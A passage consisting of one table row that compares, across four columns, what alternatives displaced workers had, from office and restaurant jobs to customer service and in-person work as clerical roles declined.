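| Alternatives for workers | Growing office and restaurant work, though many older operators stopped working | Growing customer service work, with little record of who moved into it | Growing service employment at home, with little record of what happened to displaced agents | Fewer clerical jobs, so more dependence on in-person work and on new tasks |
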